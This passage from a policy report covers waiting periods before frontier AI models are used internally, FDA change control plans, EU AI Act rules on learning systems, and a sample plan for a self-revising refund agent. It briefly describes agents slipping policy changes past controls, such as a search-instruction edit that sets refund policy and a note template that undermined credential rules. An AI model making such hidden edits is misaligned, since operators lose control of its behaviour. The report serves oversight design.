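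A better remedy is to restrict how the company uses the results. Researchers could use the new model for safety work straight away, but the company would keep the resulting data, graders and training methods out of its next model until the wait ended. It could make exceptions for urgent repairs. Someone outside the research team would have to classify unclear cases, and Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could do this. Researchers could still apply ideas they remembered from the work during the two-week wait, but the rule would stop the most direct transfer.

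### Rivals that do not wait

A developer that waits alone may fall behind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei's proposed law would also make Google wait, but not developers in China.

The 14-day rule is a modest risk for Anthropic, which keeps its older models running and can still launch the new one. A 90-day wait could erase its lead over an American rival, which is a good reason for a law that imposes the wait on all American developers at once.

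ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models and from methods that American companies have shown to work. If American companies delay their releases, Chinese developers also have to wait for new models to learn from, so the gap may hardly change.

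That argument supports withheld releases more than it supports waiting periods. Anthropic's rule lets the company release a model to the public, where competitors can study it, while its own researchers still can't use it to develop the next one. ChinaTalk expects that limits on companies' methods, including the use of AI to automate research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

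Lifland agrees that the wait would help but thinks it is far too short. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, longer than the American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

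### The power of the regulator

The founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He also fears that established companies will write the rules and shut out newcomers. The law would exempt most small firms because it would apply only to frontier developers, but Tech Trenches notes that a company trying to reach the frontier would bear the same costs as established developers with much less money.

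A fixed wait gives officials less discretion than most alternatives, because it treats every covered company alike and ends on a known date. Officials can still decide which models it covers and whether to extend it. If there were no limit on extensions, an agency could keep one company's best model out of research while a favoured competitor went ahead.

Amodei's broader proposal would also let the government block training, internal use and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather have the government make them than the companies. Congress could limit the length of each extension, require the agency to publish its reasons, and let companies appeal to a court. For a simple waiting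 period, these limits would reduce safety only slightly, because the agency could still renew an extension when it had evidence of danger.

The regulator may also be too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write requirements a determined company couldn't get around. A waiting period is easier to enforce than a requirement to assess risks well, provided that inspectors can see when training ended and what the company has used the model for since.

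## Change plans approved in advance in medical device and EU law

A regulator can also approve changes to a product before the developer makes them. The United States does this for medical software that learns, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar rule. The developer submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and which results would rule them out. Once the plan has passed review, the developer can make those changes without seeking approval again.

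The evidence comes from regulators' documents, legal and scientific commentary, and one company's study of its own device. Almost none of it concerns agents that edit themselves, and none concerns AI that speeds up AI research.

### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In 2019, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguished "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan could get different answers in March and June. The AI products the FDA had cleared by then were typically locked, and significant changes to them were likely to need a new review.

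The FDA's term "locked" describes a whole algorithm, so if the shop's agent can rewrite its greeting, it is adaptive in the FDA's sense even if the shop has locked its refund limit. The definition also fits language models badly, because a model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question in two ways even when nobody has changed it.

The paper divides adaptation into learning, when the algorithm works out how to change, and updating, when the new version goes into use. An acceptance gate belongs between these two stages.

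### The three parts of a plan

Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve change plans in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, and the August 2025 edition keeps them. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer has to follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its approval routes for devices.

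The first part of the plan describes the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The plan should also state how often the changes will happen, whether they will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals, and whether a person or software will apply them. The FDA will consider plans in which software applies changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit what such updates can do.

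The second part is the protocol, which covers how the manufacturer collects data, retrains the model, tests it and releases it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who develop the model. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version to detect slow drift. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't make the change.

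The third part, an impact assessment, weighs each change's benefits and risks, considers how the changes affect one another, and describes their cumulative effect. This addresses the danger that rules that passed a gate individually could do harm in combination. But the manufacturer writes the assessment before the changes exist, so it can only cover interactions that someone foresaw.

### When the manufacturer has to ask again

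By law, a plan can't take a device beyond its intended use, and the FDA considers most changes to the conditions or patients a device is approved for too difficult to judge in advance. Changes to the plan itself generally need a new submission, so a manufacturer can't use the plan to loosen its own tests.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the manufacturer must make each change exactly as the plan prescribes. Selling a device after departing from the plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order.

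The 2024 guidance illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while still detecting nearly as many emergencies | A claim that the monitor predicts emergencies before they start |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients instead of doctors |
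| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube software | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detection of collapsed lungs |

The ventilator example is the most useful for self-revision. Retraining was on the plan's list of allowed changes, but the manufacturer also replaced the standard that defines a correct answer, and that alone puts the change outside the plan. An operator can apply the same rule to its evaluator by counting a revision as passing only if it passes the approved test.

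### How one manufacturer used its plan

Fibresolve is a program that reads chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the second version, which they developed under that plan. The first version used only the scan. The one planned change adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the program falls back on the first version.

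The developers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version recognised 37 of the 83, compared with 34 for the old one, and correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. These gains are small enough to be due to chance. The new version still passed, because the plan required only that it meet the original minimum standards and that the developers show, with statistical confidence, that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on either measure.

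That margin is wide enough that a version that recognised almost five percentage points fewer patients would still have passed, given a spread similar to the one in the study, so the comparison with the original device matters.

The company had also validated the first version on these 300 patients. Testing both versions on the same people makes the comparison more precise, and none of them were in the training data. Reusing them once probably does little harm, but repeated reuse would risk overfitting, and the FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance how they will prevent it.

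### The wider record

The Fibresolve case shows that a manufacturer can carry out a plan and report the result, but it covers one planned change, which the device's own developers tested. Few manufacturers appear to have published such results, so it isn't clear how often plans prevent harmful changes or how often manufacturers have to abandon them.

The record also contains little about language models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026), a review of AI governance, calls change plans the "standout innovation" of the FDA's system, but reports that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device. It finds that the system is stronger at reviewing devices before sale than at monitoring them afterwards, which is a particular weakness for products that keep changing. It also raises concerns about the FDA's capacity to review devices after staff cuts of about 15 per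 cent.

Even measuring an adaptive device is difficult, because the test data change along with the model. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), FDA scientists Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues propose separating three effects: improvement on current data, changes in performance caused by the data, and how well the model keeps what it had learned. Suppose the shop's agent scores 80 on last year's cases, and a revised version scores 80 on this year's. If the old version scores only 74 on this year's cases, they are harder, and the revision has gained six points on them. If the revised version scores 77 on last year's cases, it has also lost three points on those.

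### The EU's rule on predetermined changes

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

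Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The effect is similar to that of an American change plan, but for many high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve the list of changes. Most medical devices that count as high-risk, however, need an independent assessor.

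Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The shop's agent has this problem when well-rated refunds become precedents in its memory. A list of permitted changes wouldn't prevent that, because each new memory could be of a permitted kind.

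None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Medical devices fall in the second group, as Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) confirm in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The European Commission may also relax some of the Act's requirements for devices where device law gives equivalent protection.

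The EU rule therefore has no track record yet. Device law is a separate obstacle, because an update can count as a significant change and require a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. The Commission proposed a reform in December 2025 that would add change plans to device law, but legislators were still negotiating it in August 2026.

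### A plan for the support agent

A refund agent isn't a medical device and probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the shop has no legal duty to write a change plan. It could still use one to connect its two gates. Approving the plan would be the enabling gate, and the protocol would set the rules for the acceptance gate. A short version might read as follows, with invented figures:

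> Once a week, the agent may revise its greeting, its explanations of shop policy and its search instructions, up to 1,000 words in total. Software that the agent can't edit tests each revision, alongside the original and current versions, on 300 requests that the agent should refuse and 500 valid claims. The revision must refuse at least 294 of the 300 and pay at least 465 of the 500. If it fails, the software records the result and keeps the current version. If it passes, it serves a tenth of customers for a week before it serves the rest. The main risk is that friendlier wording makes the agent more lenient, so staff also read a sample of refund conversations every week and compare the current version with the original every three months. The plan doesn't cover changes to the refund limit, the tests, the pass marks, the agent's permissions or the plan itself, each of which needs a new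 decision by the service manager.

A clearer explanation of delivery times or a better way to search for old orders would fit this plan. Raising the refund limit to 250 dollars would not fit, even if the revised agent passed every test, because it changes what the agent may do. Removing ten refusal tests that "no longer seem relevant" wouldn't fit either. The agent could suggest both changes, but they would go to the service manager.

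Unlike the FDA, which is independent of the device manufacturer, the service manager who approves the plan works for the shop, which the state AI laws don't cover. The finance manager's power to reverse the decision partly substitutes for independent approval.

### Changes that nobody can list beforehand

A change plan suits a developer who knows what it wants to improve. Freyer and colleagues object that developers of innovative medical AI often can't foresee their changes when they apply for approval, and that plans don't accommodate open-ended learning. The objection is sound, though one of the group works for the device maker Philips, which would benefit from more flexible rules. The objection is even stronger for an agent that devises both the kind of change it makes and the details.

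The shop's plan restricts where the agent may write, but it can't fully restrict what the agent writes there. A search instruction could tell the agent to look up a customer's past complaints and grant a refund to anyone who has complained twice. The plan would allow this edit because it changes a search instruction, even though it effectively sets refund policy. In the experiments on masked erosion, a note template undermined the credential rules in a similar way.

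A plan could instead allow any revision that passes the tests. That would give the agent much more freedom, and it may be enough for low-stakes wording. But the tests would then have to catch every kind of harm, including kinds nobody foresaw when writing the tests. In the FDA's patient monitor example, the plan measures false alarms and the detection of emergencies. One retrained version only matches its predecessor on both, but it can also predict emergencies. The manufacturer notices the new ability and wants to advertise it, which prompts a new submission. A support agent, however, can start using a new ability without anyone making a claim about it.

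The problem grows if another model decides which revisions are good. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for language models that act as judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks how to evaluate a supervising agent but doesn't specify what evidence a change selected by such a judge would need. The article proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such change. For the shop, the equivalent would be to have staff read conversations without seeing the judge's scores.

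*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes medical agents that improve through their own experience as a goal not yet reached. Regulators may therefore have some time to work out how to approve them, but operators of ordinary agents can already turn on this kind of self-improvement.

A practical compromise is to use the plan for familiar changes and send new kinds to a person for review. Software can check which file a revision touches and how long it is, and a separate model can flag any revision that seems to do something the plan doesn't describe. The agent shouldn't classify its own revisions, because a wrong label would let a change skip that review. If staff keep approving the same new kind of change, they can add it and a test for it to the next version of the plan.

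The shop can check whether a change plan is worth the trouble while the agent is only logging its rewrites, before any take effect. Staff can compare 90 of the rewrites with a draft plan. If 80 fit, the plan will save a lot of reviewing. If only 20 fit, most of the rewrites are of kinds that nobody listed, and the shop should keep having a person approve them.
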